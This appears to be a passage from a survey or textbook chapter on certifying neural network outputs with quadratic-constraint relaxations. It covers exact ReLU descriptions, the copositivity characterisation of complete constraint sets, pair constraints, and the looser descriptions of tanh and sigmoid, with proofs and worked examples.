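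Even as a measure of abstraction, the area can mislead, because it ignores the specification. Li and colleagues compare two neurons whose outputs have equal weight in the result, one with inputs in $[-2,18]$ and the other in $[-4,4]$. The areas between their chords and the ReLU graph are 18 and 8. At the point where the relaxed network violates the property, however, the inputs are 8 and 0, and the chord lies 1 above the ReLU for the wide neuron and 2 above it for the narrow one. Splitting the narrow neuron into its active and inactive cases removes the larger error at that point, so Li and colleagues choose which neuron to split by its gap there, weighted by its effect on the output.

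*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) raises the same problem for the choice of lines. Most methods choose, for each neuron, the upper and lower lines with the smallest area between them, but these lines may not give the tightest output bound that linear descriptions can achieve.

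## Why ReLU can be described exactly, and what that requires

In the one-neuron example, abstraction error disappeared once the QC family contained $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ as well as the sector constraint, because together these constraints describe ReLU exactly. Imposing them on every neuron of a ReLU network removes abstraction error for any output quantity, provided the input set also has an exact description.

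### Three constraints and what each removes

For a neuron with input $t$ and output $y$, the exact description is

$$y(y-t)=0,\qquad y\ge0,\qquad y\ge t .$$

The equation $y(y-t)=0$ allows only $y=0$ and $y=t$. When $t$ is negative, $y\ge0$ rules out $y=t$, and when $t$ is positive, $y\ge t$ rules out $y=0$. The only value left is $\max(0,t)$. Raghunathan and colleagues call this reformulation the key insight behind their relaxation.

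None of the three is dispensable. The table shows what happens for $t$ in $[-1,3]$ when a family leaves one of them out.

| Constraint left out | Outputs that remain possible | Output quantity | $p^*$ | $p_Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y(y-t)=0$ | any value from $\max(0,t)$ upwards | $y$ | 3 | unbounded |
| $y\ge0$ | 0 or $t$ for negative $t$ | $-y$ | 0 | 1 |
| $y\ge t$ | 0 or $t$ for positive $t$ | $t-y$ | 0 | 3 |

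Khalife and colleagues replace the equation with the sector inequality $y(t-y)\ge0$. This describes the same set, because the two linear constraints already imply $y(y-t)\ge0$, and the two inequalities together give $y(y-t)=0$. However, keeping the full equation lets its weight take either sign in the semidefinite program.

For any input to the first layer, the only neuron outputs that satisfy the exact ReLU constraints are the true ones. These outputs determine the inputs to the second layer, and so on to the last. If the input constraints also admit only allowed inputs, the described set $D_Q$ equals the set $G$ of signals the network produces on allowed inputs, so $p_Q=p^*$ for every output quantity, linear or not. If the input description is loose, for example because a ball has replaced the cube, the activations are still exact, but $D_Q$ also contains signals from inputs that are not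 allowed.

### The constant entry and the flipped ReLU

The constraints $y\ge0$ and $y\ge t$ are linear, so writing them as quadratic forms requires the constant entry in the vector $(t,y,1)$. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual definition of a quadratic constraint in robust control doesn't include this entry.

Without the constant, every term of the form is a square or a product of two variables, so changing the sign of all the variables changes nothing:

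$$\begin{bmatrix}t\\y\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}t\\y\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-t\\-y\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}-t\\-y\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the point $(t,y)$ satisfies a quadratic constraint without a constant entry, so does $(-t,-y)$. Reversing the signs of every point on the ReLU graph gives the graph of the flipped ReLU, $-\max(0,-t)=\min(0,t)$. The flipped ReLU therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind that ReLU satisfies.

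Using only constant-free activation constraints can leave a large abstraction error. In the one-neuron network with $x$ in $[-1,3]$, the output quantity $x/4-y$ has a true worst case of 0. ReLU produces the points $(-3,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so every constant-free constraint that ReLU satisfies also accepts their negatives, $(3,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Both negatives lie in the box, and they are the corners where the output quantity reached $\tfrac34$ under the box and sector constraints. The abstraction error is therefore at least $\tfrac34$, however many constant-free activation constraints are used.

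### Every constant-free constraint that ReLU satisfies

Some applications do work without the constant, particularly the stability analysis of systems that contain a neural network. There the question is how much a family of constant-free constraints can achieve. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, answered it by finding all of them. Their subject is the repeated ReLU, the function $\Phi$ that applies ReLU to each of $n$ inputs. They characterise every symmetric $2n\times2n$ matrix $M$ such that

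$$\begin{bmatrix}t\\ \Phi(t)\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}t\\ \Phi(t)\end{bmatrix}\ge0\qquad\text{for all } t\in\mathbb R^n .$$

The characterisation uses copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix $A$ is copositive if $a^\top Aa\ge0$ for every vector $a$ with no negative entries. Positive semidefinite matrices satisfy this inequality for every vector, so they are all copositive. The converse is false. For example, the matrix with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is copositive because its quadratic form, $2a_1a_2$, is never negative when $a_1,a_2\ge0$, but it is not positive semidefinite because it has an eigenvalue of $-1$.

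Let $\Delta$ be a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all $1$ or $-1$. There are $2^n$ such matrices, one for each pattern of signs. Define

$$M_\Delta=\begin{bmatrix}\Delta\\ \tfrac12(I+\Delta)\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}\Delta\\ \tfrac12(I+\Delta)\end{bmatrix}.$$

Their Theorem 1 states that ReLU satisfies the constraint given by $M$ if and only if $M_\Delta$ is copositive for all $2^n$ choices of $\Delta$.

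The proof uses the fact that ReLU is linear once the signs of its inputs are fixed. For any $t$, let $\Delta$ be the diagonal matrix of the signs of its entries (counting zero as positive), and let $a$ be the vector of their absolute values, so $t=\Delta a$. The diagonal matrix $\tfrac12(I+\Delta)$ has a 1 for each non-negative input and a 0 for each negative one, so $\Phi(t)=\tfrac12(I+\Delta)a$. Substituting both expressions turns the quadratic form into $a^\top M_\Delta a$. If every $M_\Delta$ is copositive, this is non-negative for every $t$, so ReLU satisfies the constraint. Conversely, if some $M_\Delta$ is not copositive, there is a vector $a\ge0$ with $a^\top M_\Delta a<0$, and the input $t=\Delta a$ with its output $\tfrac12(I+\Delta)a$ violates the constraint.

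For a single neuron, the theorem reduces to two scalar inequalities in the entries $m_{11}$, $m_{12}$ and $m_{22}$ of $M$. Negative inputs require $m_{11}\ge0$, and positive inputs require $m_{11}+2m_{12}+m_{22}\ge0$. For two or more neurons, the conditions involve matrices, and copositivity matters.

### Which points satisfy all of them

A complete set of constraints is useful as a benchmark only if the set it describes is known. Write $r_i=y_i-t_i$ for the amount by which a neuron's output exceeds its input. For ReLU, $r_i=\max(0,-t_i)$, so $y_i$ and $r_i$ are both non-negative and at least one of them is zero. ReLU therefore satisfies

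$$y_ir_i=0,\qquad y_iy_j\ge0,\qquad r_ir_j\ge0,\qquad y_ir_j\ge0$$

for all pairs of neurons $i\ne j$. None of these needs a constant entry, so all of them belong to the complete set.

Now suppose that a pair of vectors $(t,y)$ satisfies all of them. No two of the numbers $y_1,\dots,y_n,r_1,\dots,r_n$ can have opposite signs, because their product would be negative, so the numbers are either all non-negative or all non-positive. In the non-negative case, $y_i\ge0$, $y_i\ge t_i$ and $y_i(y_i-t_i)=0$, which describes ReLU exactly. In the non-positive case the inequalities reverse, and $y_i=\min(0,t_i)$ for every neuron. The points that satisfy the complete set are therefore exactly those on the graph of ReLU or the graph of flipped ReLU. No constant-free family can exclude the flipped branch, so none describes ReLU more tightly.

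In their Theorem 2, Vahedi Noori and colleagues state this result for functions: only ReLU and flipped ReLU satisfy the whole set. This version assumes that there are at least two neurons and that each output depends only on its own input. With one neuron, the function that always returns 0 also satisfies the set, because it agrees with ReLU on negative inputs and with flipped ReLU on positive ones. If outputs may depend on the whole input vector, a function can follow ReLU for some vectors and flipped ReLU for others. The two assumptions together exclude such switching. If neuron 1 switched from ReLU to flipped ReLU as its input varied, while the input of neuron 2 stayed fixed at a non-zero value, the output of neuron 2 would have to change even though its own input had not.

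The proof uses the products $y_iy_j$ and $r_ir_j$ but omits the cross products $y_ir_j$, which it also needs. Without them, the function $y_1=0$, $y_2=t_2$ satisfies every constraint. The constraint $y_2r_1\ge 0$ rules this function out whenever the two inputs have the same sign, because $y_2r_1=-t_1t_2$ is then negative.

If the constant entry is available, one linear inequality is enough to separate the two branches, however many neurons there are:

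$$\sum_{i=1}^n(2y_i-t_i)\ge0 .$$

The left-hand side is $\sum_i|t_i|$ for ReLU and $-\sum_i|t_i|$ for flipped ReLU. Flipped ReLU therefore satisfies the constraint only at $t=0$, where the two functions agree.

### Leaky ReLU and Householder activations

The same method works for other piecewise linear activations. Leaky ReLU returns $t$ for positive inputs and $\alpha t$ for negative ones, with $0<\alpha<1$. It equals $\alpha t+(1-\alpha)\Phi(t)$, so an invertible linear change of variables turns its input-output pairs into those of ReLU. Its complete set is defined by the same $2^n$ copositivity conditions, with the lower block $\tfrac12(I+\Delta)$ replaced by $\alpha\Delta+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)(I+\Delta)$. With a constant entry, leaky ReLU also has an exact description like that of ReLU, and Fazlyab and colleagues use $(y-\alpha t)(y-t)=0$, $y\ge\alpha t$ and $y\ge t$.

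Householder activations, which designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks use because they preserve the length of a vector, lead to a much simpler answer. Such an activation acts on a whole vector $t$ at once. For a fixed unit vector $h$, it returns $t$ when $h^\top t\ge0$ and the mirror image $(I-2hh^\top)t$ when $h^\top t<0$. With two inputs and $h=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, it returns the larger input first and the smaller one second. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a matrix $M$ gives a valid constraint if and only if

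$$\begin{bmatrix}I\\I\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}I\\I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}I\\I-2hh^\top\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}I\\I-2hh^\top\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

These are two ordinary semidefinite conditions, whatever the dimension. The difference from ReLU comes from the shape of the regions on which each activation is linear. A Householder activation has two such regions, each a half-space. A quadratic form takes the same value at $t$ and $-t$, and at least one of these lies in the half-space, so a form that is non-negative on the half-space is non-negative everywhere, which makes it positive semidefinite. ReLU with two or more neurons is linear on regions where each input has a fixed sign. Such a region and its negative cover only part of the space, so non-negativity there is copositivity, which is weaker than positive semidefiniteness and harder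 to check.

The sign problem affects Householder activations too. The constant-free constraints allow the output to be either $t$ or its mirror image, regardless of which side of the plane $t$ lies on. The true output always satisfies $h^\top y\ge0$, so adding this one linear constraint makes the description exact. In the two-input example, this constraint requires the first output to be at least as large as the second.

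Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove the result for a single Householder group and conjecture that a similar construction works for layers that split their neurons into several groups.

### Constraints that link pairs of neurons

Once the exact constraints are in the family, every further constraint that the real network satisfies is redundant and can reduce only relaxation error. This applies to constraints on the products $y_iy_j$, $r_ir_j$ and $y_ir_j$, which link pairs of neurons, and to facts derived from pre-activation bounds. For example, if a neuron is active for every allowed input, then $y=t$, so Fazlyab and colleagues let the weight on $y\ge t$ take either sign. They do the same for the weight on the constraint that compares the slopes of two neurons, if both are always active or both are always inactive.

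That comparison is the two-point slope constraint, applied to neurons $i$ and $j$. In terms of $r_i=y_i-t_i$ it simplifies to

$$(y_i-y_j)\big((t_i-t_j)-(y_i-y_j)\big)=-(y_i-y_j)(r_i-r_j)=y_ir_j+y_jr_i-y_ir_i-y_jr_j .$$

The last two terms are zero for ReLU. The slope constraint on a pair is therefore the sum of two cross products, so it is redundant in a family that already contains each cross product separately. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove more generally that all Zames–Falb constraints, the standard class of constraints based on slopes, are redundant once the family contains the equations $y_ir_i=0$ and all copositive combinations of the $y$'s and $r$'s.

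Rescaling doesn't strengthen the slope constraint either. ReLU satisfies $\max(0,\beta t)=\beta\max(0,t)$ for every $\beta\ge0$, and *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses this property to derive constraints with a separate scale for each neuron. Scaling neuron $i$ by $\beta_i$ and neuron $j$ by $\beta_j$ before comparing their slopes multiplies $y_ir_j+y_jr_i$ by $\beta_i\beta_j$, so the constraint stays the same.

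A network with two neurons shows that some pair constraints matter and others don't. Raghunathan and colleagues use it to compare their semidefinite program with a linear one. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2).$$

The output $y_1+y_2$ equals $2x_1$ when both neurons are active and the active neuron's input when only one is, so $p^*=2$. The linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle gives 3, attained at $x=(1,0)$ with $y_1=y_2=\tfrac32$.

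The semidefinite program with the exact constraints on each neuron gives $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. In the vector picture, where $e$ is the unit vector that stands for the constant 1, each $y_i$ lies on a sphere with the vector $t_i$ as diameter, so $y_i\cdot e\le\tfrac12(t_i\cdot e+\|t_i\|)$. Adding the two bounds gives $x_1\cdot e+\tfrac12(\|t_1\|+\|t_2\|)$. The box constraints force $x_1\cdot e\le1$ and $\|t_1\|^2+\|t_2\|^2=2\|x_1\|^2+2\|x_2\|^2\le4$, so the total is at most $1+\sqrt2$. Averaging over two points attains this value:

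| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_1r_1$ | $r_1r_2$ | $y_1r_2+y_2r_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$ | $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $-0.207$ | 1 |
| 1 | $-1$ | $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$ | $1+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$ | $\tfrac12$ | $-0.207$ | 1 |

The violations of $y_1r_1=0$ cancel, as do those of $y_2r_2=0$. The slope constraint on the pair has the value 1 at both points, so adding it cannot exclude this average, and the bound stays at 2.414. This agrees with the finding by Fazlyab and colleagues that pairing neurons within a layer made no visible difference. The product $r_1r_2$, however, averages $-0.207$. Adding the constraint $r_1r_2\ge0$ excludes the average and makes a better proof possible:

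$$\tfrac{16}3-(y_1+y_2)^2=4(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac43(1-x_2^2)+4r_1r_2+\tfrac13(y_1-y_2+2r_1-2r_2)^2-4(y_1r_1+y_2r_2).$$

Every term on the right is non-negative, so $y_1+y_2\le4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$. Adding the square $(4/\sqrt3-y_1-y_2)^2$ to both sides turns this into a proof of the linear bound. The relaxation error falls from 0.414 to 0.309, and the abstraction error remains zero.

### What the complete set buys, and its price

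The complete set cannot improve the last bound. Suppose the input is $(2/\sqrt3,\,0)$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and $(1/\sqrt3,\,\pm\sqrt3)$ with probability $\tfrac16$ each, and the real network computes the outputs. Then $y_1+y_2$ equals $4/\sqrt3$ in all three cases. Each input lies outside the box, but $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ both average to 1, so the averaged box constraints hold. Since the outputs come from real ReLUs, the average also satisfies every constraint that ReLU satisfies for all inputs, with or without a constant entry. Improving the bound therefore requires constraints that combine the box with the activations.

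In general, the complete set forces the part of the moment matrix that concerns $t$ and $y$ to be a weighted sum of the product tables of actual ReLU signals, or a limit of such sums. One neuron's error can then no longer cancel another's in the semidefinite program, but the program can still use signals that start from inputs outside the allowed set.

A family that takes less computation gives part of this benefit. Every constant-free quadratic form in $(t,y)$ is also a quadratic form in $(r,y)$, since $t=y-r$. ReLU reaches only the non-negative vectors $(r,y)$ in which $r_i$ or $y_i$ is zero for each neuron. The complete set contains every form that is non-negative on these vectors, so it needs one condition per sign pattern. A form belongs to the second family if adding some multiple of each $y_ir_i$ makes it copositive, meaning non-negative on all non-negative vectors $(r,y)$. This replaces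 $2^n$ conditions of size $n$ with one condition of size $2n$. Both families describe the same points, because the products in the proof above belong to both. The complete set still gives smaller bounds in a recurrent-network example by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, and that difference is entirely relaxation error.

The exact description requires one copositivity condition per sign pattern, so ten neurons give 1,024 conditions and fifty give more than $10^{15}$. Even a single condition is hard to check, because deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. An exact description therefore moves the difficulty from describing the activations to proving the conditions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace each copositivity condition with a sufficient one, that the matrix be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. The two conditions are equivalent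 for matrices of size up to four, but from size five some copositive matrices have no such decomposition. The semidefinite program still needs one constraint per sign pattern.

Khalife and colleagues judge the complete set too computationally demanding to impose across all of a network's hidden neurons, so they divide the neurons into blocks of at most ten. On each block they impose the family that needs less computation, with the same sufficient condition in place of copositivity. The blocks can follow the order of the neurons, even across layers, or group neurons in a layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. On ACAS Xu, a set of benchmark networks for aircraft collision avoidance, adding these constraints narrowed the average interval certified for the first output from 182.2 to 128.2, entirely by reducing relaxation error. The average solver time per bound rose from 8.3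 to 239 seconds.

Work on recurrent networks has also used smaller families of constraints, which can link the same neuron at different time steps as well as different neurons at one step. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives such constraints for a single ReLU and leaves open whether the complete set could give better results. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, extend them to many neurons and prove that letting the constraints reach further back in time never makes the optimal bound worse.

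## Smooth activations, where the description itself is loose

Three constraints per neuron describe ReLU exactly, but no finite QC family exactly describes the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A certificate for a network with these activations therefore starts from a set larger than the true one, and the choice of constraints determines the size of the abstraction error.

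### Why no finite family is exact

A semialgebraic set is a finite union of sets, each defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The described set of a finite QC family is always semialgebraic. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) sorts activation functions by this property. The ReLU graph is semialgebraic, so the paper's analysis starts from an exact description of a ReLU controller. For an activation whose graph is not semialgebraic, the analysis needs a larger semialgebraic set that contains the graph.

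The graph of tanh is not semialgebraic over any interval. Suppose that finitely many inequalities $g_1\ge0,\dots,g_m\ge0$ described it exactly. At a graph point where every $g_i$ was strictly positive, continuity would make them all positive at nearby points off the graph too. So at least one $g_i$ is zero at each graph point, and the product $P=g_1g_2\cdots g_m$ satisfies

$$P(x,\tanh x)=0$$

along the whole interval. Now write $\tanh x=(w-1)/(w+1)$ with $w=e^{2x}$ and clear the denominators. The result is a polynomial in $x$ and $e^{2x}$ that is zero on an interval, and hence for every real $x$. As $x$ grows, the highest power of $e^{2x}$ outgrows all the other terms, so its coefficient must be zero, and the same argument removes each lower power in turn. Then $P$ itself is zero, which is impossible for a product of non-zero polynomials. The sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, $\tfrac12(1+\tanh\tfrac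 x2)$, so the same conclusion holds for it.

Adding variables does not let a finite family of quadratic constraints (QCs) describe the tanh graph exactly. Kojima and Tunçel (2000), in *Cones of Matrices and Successive Convex Relaxations of Nonconvex Sets*, turn a cubic inequality into quadratic ones by introducing a new variable for a product of two old ones, and the same method works for any polynomial. But eliminating variables from a semialgebraic set always leaves a semialgebraic set (the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem), and the tanh graph is not semialgebraic. The theorem also implies that the convex hull of a semialgebraic set is semialgebraic. Over $[0,2]$, the tanh curve is the upper edge of the convex hull of its graph, so that hull is not semialgebraic. Every finite QC family therefore has a positive abstraction error for at least one linear output quantity, although it may have none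 for others.

A curved activation can still have an exact quadratic description. For $x\ge0$, the single equation $x-y-xy=0$ exactly describes the softsign function, $x/(1+|x|)$. Detailleur and colleagues propose two semialgebraic functions that resemble tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), so that a designer can use them in a controller and keep an exact description. A certificate for such a controller does not apply to the original tanh network unless someone also bounds the effect of replacing tanh with the new function.

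### Sectors and output bounds

The simplest constraint on tanh is the global sector, $y(x-y)\ge0$, which places the output between 0 and the input. For the sigmoid, the sector starts from the point $(0,\tfrac12)$, and the slope of the curve never exceeds $\tfrac14$, so

$$\big(y-\tfrac12\big)\big(\tfrac x4+\tfrac12-y\big)\ge0 .$$

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, call this bound "very conservative". At $x=8$ the sigmoid equals 0.9997, but the sector allows any output from 0.5 to 2.5. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope range as $[0,1]$, which is valid but would raise the upper limit at $x=8$ to 8.5.

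Output bounds remove the worst of this excess. Tanh always satisfies $1-y^2\ge0$ and the sigmoid satisfies $y(1-y)\ge0$, whatever the input.

Pre-activation bounds, the limits on a neuron's input that a solver computes before the certificate, allow a narrower sector. Interval bound propagation takes the least computation to obtain them. It takes the range of each output in one layer and adds up the worst-case contributions to each input of the next. The ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ is 1 at the origin and falls as $x$ moves away from it. If the input lies in $[\underline x,\overline x]$ and the interval excludes zero, the output therefore lies between the lines through the origin with slopes $\tanh(\underline x)/\underline x$ and $\tanh(\overline x)/\overline x$. If the interval contains zero, Fazlyab and colleagues use the smaller of these two slopes as the lower one and 1 as the upper one.

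A fitted sector is weak far from the origin because its two lines spread apart. For inputs in $[3,4]$, the slopes are 0.332 and 0.250, and the sector allows a range of outputs 0.25 wide at $x=3$ and 0.33 wide at $x=4$. The output bounds $\tanh3\le y\le\tanh4$ allow a range only 0.004 wide.

A certificate can also intersect several sectors. The two lines bounding a sector can cross at any point on the curve, and at that input the constraint allows only the true output. Each additional sector can therefore make the description exact at another input. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate this with three sectors for tanh. Newton and Papachristodoulou use two each for tanh and the sigmoid, placed to follow the curve on both sides of its inflection point, where it changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. The second sector doubles the number of sector inequalities and increases the computation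 needed to solve the semidefinite program.

### One tanh neuron on [0,2]

Let $y=\tanh x$ with $x$ in $[0,2]$, and let $\kappa=\tanh2\approx0.964$ and $\alpha=\kappa/2\approx0.482$. The line $y=\alpha x$ is the chord joining the two ends of the graph. The output quantity is $y-\alpha x$, the height of the curve above this chord. It is largest where the slope of the curve, $1-\tanh^2x$, equals $\alpha$, at $x\approx0.907$, and its maximum is $p^*\approx0.283$.

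The family that consists of the input box $x(2-x)\ge0$ and the fitted sector $(y-\alpha x)(x-y)\ge0$ allows any $y$ between $\alpha x$ and $x$. The largest height is at the corner $(2,2)$, so $p_Q=2(1-\alpha)\approx1.036$. The S-procedure proves the same number. With $u=2(1-\alpha)-(y-\alpha x)$ and $v=(1-\alpha)(2-x)$,

$$u=\frac{(y-\alpha x)(x-y)}{2(1-\alpha)}+\frac{1-\alpha}2\,x(2-x)+\frac{(u-\frac v2)^2+\frac34v^2}{2(1-\alpha)} .$$

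Every term on the right is non-negative on the described set, so $u\ge0$ and $d_Q=p_Q$.

Now add the output bound $y(\kappa-y)\ge0$. The corner of the described set moves to $(\kappa,\kappa)$, and $p_Q$ falls to $\kappa(1-\alpha)\approx0.499$. The sector with weight $\alpha/((1-\alpha)\kappa)$ and the output bound with weight $(1-\alpha)/\kappa$ prove it:

$$\kappa(1-\alpha)-(y-\alpha x)=\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\kappa}(y-\alpha x)(x-y)+\frac{1-\alpha}{\kappa}\,y(\kappa-y)+\sigma,$$

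$$\sigma=\frac1{(1-\alpha)\kappa}\Big[\Big(\alpha(\kappa-x)-\tfrac{1+\alpha}2(\kappa-y)\Big)^2+\tfrac34(1-\alpha)^2(\kappa-y)^2\Big].$$

The certified bound again equals the constrained worst case, so the whole gap of 0.217 is abstraction error.

A second sector does better than the output bound. Chords from the right end of the graph, $(2,\kappa)$, to its other points have slopes between $\delta=1-\kappa^2\approx0.071$ and $\alpha$, which gives the constraint $(y-\alpha x)(\kappa-\delta(2-x)-y)\ge0$. Both sectors contain the factor $s=y-\alpha x$. Adding them, with weight $(\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$ on the first and $(1-\alpha)/(1-\delta)$ on the second, gives $s(p-s)\ge0$, where $p=(1-\alpha)(\kappa-2\delta)/(1-\delta)\approx0.459$. The identity $p-s=\tfrac1p\big[s(p-s)+(p-s)^2\big]$ then proves $s\le p$. The lines $y=x$ and $y=\kappa-\delta(2-x)$ meet at a point of the described set where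 $s=p$, so $p_Q=d_Q\approx0.459$. Adding a third sector that crosses the curve at $x=0.907$ lowers $p_Q$ to 0.355.

A single well-chosen line removes the error. For any slope $m$, the line $y=mx+b$ lies on or above the curve when $b$ is the largest value of $\tanh x-mx$ over the interval. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* notes that this value has a closed form, because the maximum lies either at an end of the interval or where the slope of tanh equals $m$. With $m=\alpha$ the offset is 0.283, and the constraint $y\le\alpha x+0.283$ gives $p_Q=d_Q=p^*$. However, this line depends on the output quantity, and a neuron in a large network needs different lines for the many outputs it contributes to.

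| Output quantity | QC family | $p^*$ | $p_Q$ | $d_Q$ | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y-\alpha x$ | box, global sector | 0.283 | 1.036 | 1.036 | 0.753 | 0 |
| $y-\alpha x$ | box, fitted sector | 0.283 | 1.036 | 1.036 | 0.753 | 0 |
| $y-\alpha x$ | box, fitted sector, output bound | 0.283 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.217 | 0 |
| $y-\alpha x$ | box, sectors at both ends | 0.283 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0 |
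| $y-\alpha x$ | box, tangent line of slope $\alpha$ | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha x-y$ | box, global sector | 0 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| $\alpha x-y$ | box, fitted sector | 0 | 0 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.129 |

Fitting the sector makes no difference to $y-\alpha x$, because the upper line $y=x$ stays where it was. For the opposite quantity, $\alpha x-y$, it removes the abstraction error completely, since the lower line moves up to the chord. A relaxation error of $(1-\alpha)/4$ appears in its place. The bound follows from

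$$\tfrac{1-\alpha}4-(\alpha x-y)=\frac{(y-\alpha x)(x-y)}{1-\alpha}+\tfrac{1-\alpha}4\,x(2-x)+\frac{\big(y-\alpha x-\frac{1-\alpha}2(x-1)\big)^2}{1-\alpha},$$

and averaging over the two points where $x=\tfrac12(1\pm\sqrt3)$ and the square vanishes shows that no other weights improve it. Adding the redundant constraint $y\ge\alpha x$ closes the gap, as the chord did for ReLU.

### Quadratics from samples, with proofs

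Sectors, lines and output bounds are special quadratics. Khalife and colleagues search over all of them. Their method looks for functions

$$q(x,y)=c_1x^2+c_2y^2+c_3xy+c_4x+c_5y+c_6$$

that are non-negative on the graph and negative at points off it. It guesses candidates from data and then proves each one.

The guessing stage splits the input range into overlapping pieces, so that each candidate can follow one feature of the curve. For each piece, it samples graph points from the piece, graph points from the whole range, and points off the graph that the constraint should exclude. It then finds the six coefficients of $q$ by solving a convex quadratic program that penalizes large coefficients and violations of $q\ge\bar\gamma$ at the graph points and $q\le-\bar\gamma$ at the excluded points, where $\bar\gamma$ is a small margin. This is the same kind of problem as training a soft-margin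 support vector machine to separate two classes of points. The result is only a guess, because $q$ could be negative on the graph between the samples.

The proving stage uses sums of squares. If polynomial inequalities $g_j\ge0$ describe the graph, the method looks for sums of squares $\sigma_j$ such that

$$q-\sum_j\sigma_jg_j$$

is itself a sum of squares, which a semidefinite program can decide once the degrees are fixed. Such an identity proves that $q\ge0$ on the graph. The graph of tanh has no such description, so the method encloses it in a strip. On each subinterval it replaces tanh by a polynomial $p$ with a known error $\varepsilon$ and proves $q\ge0$ wherever $|y-p(x)|\le\varepsilon$. A quadratic that touches the graph will generally fail this test, because the strip extends to both sides of the curve. The margin in the guessing stage leaves some room for the strip.

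For tanh on $[-20,20]$, Khalife and colleagues generated candidates on four pieces of the negative half, two for upper bounds and two for lower bounds, using 5,000 samples from the whole range. They got the mirror images from the symmetry of tanh. For the proofs, they used constants on the tails beyond $\pm6$ and polynomials of degree seven on eight intervals between $-6$ and $6$. The final family has nine constraints: eight from the samples and $1-y^2\ge0$.

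The family was tested on random networks with 10 to 40 inputs, two to six hidden layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer, with results averaged over 100 networks for each of 27 sizes. With only the global sector and $1-y^2\ge0$, the same semidefinite program gave output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider. The larger family takes more time, averaging 378 seconds per network at the largest size, against 17.6 seconds for the two generic constraints.

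Comparisons with other tools give mixed results. α-CROWN encloses each activation between two straight lines and optimises their slopes. On networks with 16 neurons per layer, its intervals were on average 7.9% narrower than those from the nine quadratics. With 64 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were wider at every depth and input size, by up to 26.6%. On a trained aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the quadratics gave bounds only 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and took 28.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 for α-CROWN.

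The generic constraints are a weak baseline because they ignore each neuron's pre-activation bounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the nine quadratics improve on fitted or intersected sectors. The only reported results are also certified bounds, so some of the improvement could come from lower relaxation error.

Khalife and colleagues also apply the method to unit saturation, which returns $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and holds the output at $\pm1$ outside that range. They obtain five constraints. Saturation is piecewise linear, though, and five constraints written down by hand already describe it exactly:

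$$1-y^2\ge0,\quad(1-x)(1-y)\ge0,\quad(1+x)(1+y)\ge0,\quad(x-y)(1+y)\ge0,\quad(y-x)(1-y)\ge0 .$$

For $x>1$, the first two constraints allow only $y=1$, and for $x<-1$, the first and third allow only $y=-1$. For $-1\le x\le 1$, the last two force $y=x$.

### An exact description from infinitely many balls

The impossibility result applies to finite families. Kojima and Tunçel observe that infinitely many quadratic inequalities can describe any closed set. Every point $z_0$ outside such a set is the centre of a ball that misses the set, and the constraint

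$$\|z-z_0\|^2\ge r^2$$

excludes the inside of that ball. Taking one ball for every outside point leaves only the set itself. The infinite family of balls that miss the tanh graph therefore describes tanh exactly, with no abstraction error. Finitely many balls come as close as desired, because the described set of the sector and output bound is bounded, and finitely many balls cover all of its points beyond any chosen distance from the graph.

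This is a serious objection to splitting the gap at all. If adding constraints can always drive abstraction error to zero, its size reflects the choice of constraints rather than a property of tanh.

The balls achieve so little because the lifted program only requires a constraint to hold on average. For a probability distribution with mean $\bar z$, the average of $\|z-z_0\|^2$ is $\|\bar z-z_0\|^2$ plus the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. A distribution with total variance of at least $r^2$ therefore satisfies the ball constraint even if its mean is $z_0$. It also satisfies every other ball constraint with the same or a smaller radius, wherever the ball is centered.

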